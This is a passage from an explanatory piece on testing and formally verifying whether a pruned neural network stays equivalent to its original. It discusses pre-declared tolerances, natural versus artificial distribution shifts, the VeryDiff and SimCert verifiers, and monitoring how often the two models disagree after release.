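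The engineer has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, or they can pick one that the network meets. Setting it first seems to be rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical tolerance declared in advance. None came with the individual answers for the tasks behind the claim either, so readers couldn't run the test. Singh proposes that anyone making such a claim state the tolerance, run the paired test, report changed answers beside the change in accuracy, compare the sample size with the size required, and publish the individual answers.

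Allowing a pruned model to lose half a point of accuracy is a convention, not a safety limit. If the system handles a million images a day, that loss means 5,000 extra mistakes daily, which may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for detecting pedestrians.

### Artificial corruptions and real shifts

Critics of tests like CIFAR-10-C often object that artificial corruptions predict real shifts poorly. Real fog comes with low light, wet surfaces and different traffic, and the camera adjusts its exposure. Whitening a sunny photograph to simulate fog reproduces only some of these changes.

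A good result on artificial noise may not carry over to a shift of another kind. Michaelis and colleagues found that their object detectors' gains on artificial corruptions carried over to real rain and snow, but similar gains in Wu and colleagues' sparse networks hardly carried over to ImageNetV2's new photographs. Liebenwein and colleagues included two natural test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ObjectNet, but their summary figures are averages that don't show the effect of natural shifts separately.

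Artificial corruptions are still useful because the engineer controls the cause and severity. If accuracy falls only under noise, the engineer knows what to fix. Natural images can then show whether the fix works when several things change at once, including things nobody thought to simulate.

The main drawback of natural test sets is their small size. If pruning changes whether the model is right on 10% of the images, the roughly 2,000 photographs in CIFAR-10.1 are too few to confirm that the loss in accuracy is within any tolerance smaller than about 1.8 percentage points.

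Most of the additional natural images don't need labels. When both networks give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. A person only has to label the images on which the networks disagree, and should do so without knowing which network gave which answer. If the networks disagree on 12% of 25,000 images, that is 3,000 labels. These labels are enough to calculate the difference in accuracy, but estimating the accuracy of either network also requires labels for a random sample of the images on which they agree.

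### Proving that two networks are equivalent

A test covers only the inputs in it. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a defined region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount in any pixel.

Checking two networks separately works badly. Suppose one computes *x* and the other 0.99*x*, for *x* between 0 and 1. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 0.99, so from these ranges alone the difference could be anything from −0.99 to 1. Subtracting first gives 0.01*x*, which is never more than 0.01. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove that two identical networks were the same, for this kind of reason. Differential verification avoids the problem by following the difference between the networks from layer to layer. If *W* and *W*′ are the two networks' weights in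 a layer, *x* the signal entering that layer in the parent, and *d* the difference that has built up so far, the new difference is

$$d_{\text{new}} = (W - W')\,x + W'd + (b - b')$$

where *b* and *b*′ are constants that the layer adds. The verifier then has to bound how the next activation step changes this difference.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describe three things that such a proof can establish for a region:

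- Every output of the two networks differs by less than a tolerance ε.
- The two networks always give the same label.
- The two networks give the same label whenever the parent's confidence is above a chosen level.

Most engineers would want the pruned model to give the same label as its parent on every input, but this usually fails over a large region. Pruning shifts the decision boundary at least slightly, so some inputs near it change their label. Requiring the same label only where the parent's confidence is at least 0.90 avoids this by leaving out the parent's uncertain answers. At that confidence, the parent's raw score for its first choice beats every other score by at least ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. If pruning changes each raw score by less than half that gap, or about 1.1, the label can't change.

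This makes the third kind of proof achievable, but it excludes the inputs that matter most here. Fog and noise lower the parent's confidence, and pruned networks change their answers mostly on inputs where the parent was already unsure.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff and compared it with other verifiers, usually with a limit of two minutes per question.

| Networks | Pruned share | Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
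|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: 5 inputs, 300 neurons | 5–30% of neurons | All outputs within 0.05 | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| Handwritten digits: 784 inputs, 2 layers of 100 neurons | 5% of neurons | All outputs within 1.0 | 352 | 62 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits: up to 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 5% of neurons | One chosen output within 1.0 | 457 | 242 | 390 |

In half of the collision-avoidance cases, the tool found an input on which the pruned network differed from its parent by more than the tolerance. A random test could easily miss such an input. For the digits, each region was small, with either all pixels allowed to change slightly around a reference image or 15 to 24 chosen pixels allowed to take any value.

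For the confidence-based property, the test networks had 20 to 80 neurons per layer and sorted particle collisions at CERN. They were pruned by 10–50% and then trained further. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. Some of VeryDiff's proofs applied only when the parent's confidence was above 0.9999999, so they are hardly useful in practice.

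A newer method can cover larger regions of inputs by allowing rare exceptions. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proves that the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε on at least a chosen share of a region, such as 99.99%. Its largest example is a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, pruned by 1–15%. At a prune ratio of 10% and an ε of 0.1, the guarantee held when 30 randomly chosen pixels each changed by up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for a proof without exceptions.

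None of these networks has the convolutional layers of a ResNet, and the prune ratios are far below the 80–90% common in practice. The *SimCert* method for pruning assumes that the surviving weights are unchanged, so it doesn't cover networks retrained after pruning. The "99.99% of a region" refers to random changes in 30 pixels of one picture, whereas fog changes all 1,024. An engineer could describe simple fog as a blend of the photograph with white and, in principle, seek a proof that covers every strength of the blend, but each proof would apply to only one photograph.

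Equivalence will be hard to prove for larger networks. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks always give the same label is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reusing the parent's proofs can save time, but *MUC-G4* (2025) found that this works less well after pruning than after quantization, because pruning changes the pattern of active neurons more. A verifier can also be used during pruning. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) uses one to simplify a network while guaranteeing that it stays equivalent to the original, either exactly or within a tolerance.

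Formal proofs are therefore most useful for small networks with few inputs, such as controllers that read a few sensors. For a network that processes camera images, they can supplement a test on shifted images but can't replace it.

### Choosing a candidate and monitoring it

Engineers often produce dozens of compressed models before choosing one. The experts Boggust and colleagues consulted tracked results in large spreadsheets or switched between copies of the same tool. *Compress and Compare* instead draws the models as a family tree, in which each branch shows the step that produced the next model. Users can filter the models by size, speed and accuracy, then compare the predictions, weights and activations of a few candidates.

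Eight compression experts tried the tool, and the study suggests that it helped them work more systematically. The study doesn't show that they released safer models. The tool also depends on the data that users load, so a team that loads only clean images won't find a failure in fog.

When a team compares many candidates, say 30 models, on the same test set, part of the winner's lead is probably due to luck. The team should test the winner again on images that weren't used to choose it.

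After release, the team can send a random sample of inputs to a server that runs the parent and track how often the two models disagree, which requires no labels. With 1,000 independent images a day and a normal disagreement rate of 5%, the daily rate would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so a rise to 8% would stand out within a day. The team can then label the images on which the models disagree, and switch back to the parent or a less heavily pruned version if the pruned model is at fault.

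A rising disagreement rate is a warning sign, but a steady one is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because both models can start making the same mistake, such as labelling wet roads as rivers. The team therefore also needs people to label a small random sample of the images on which the two models agree.
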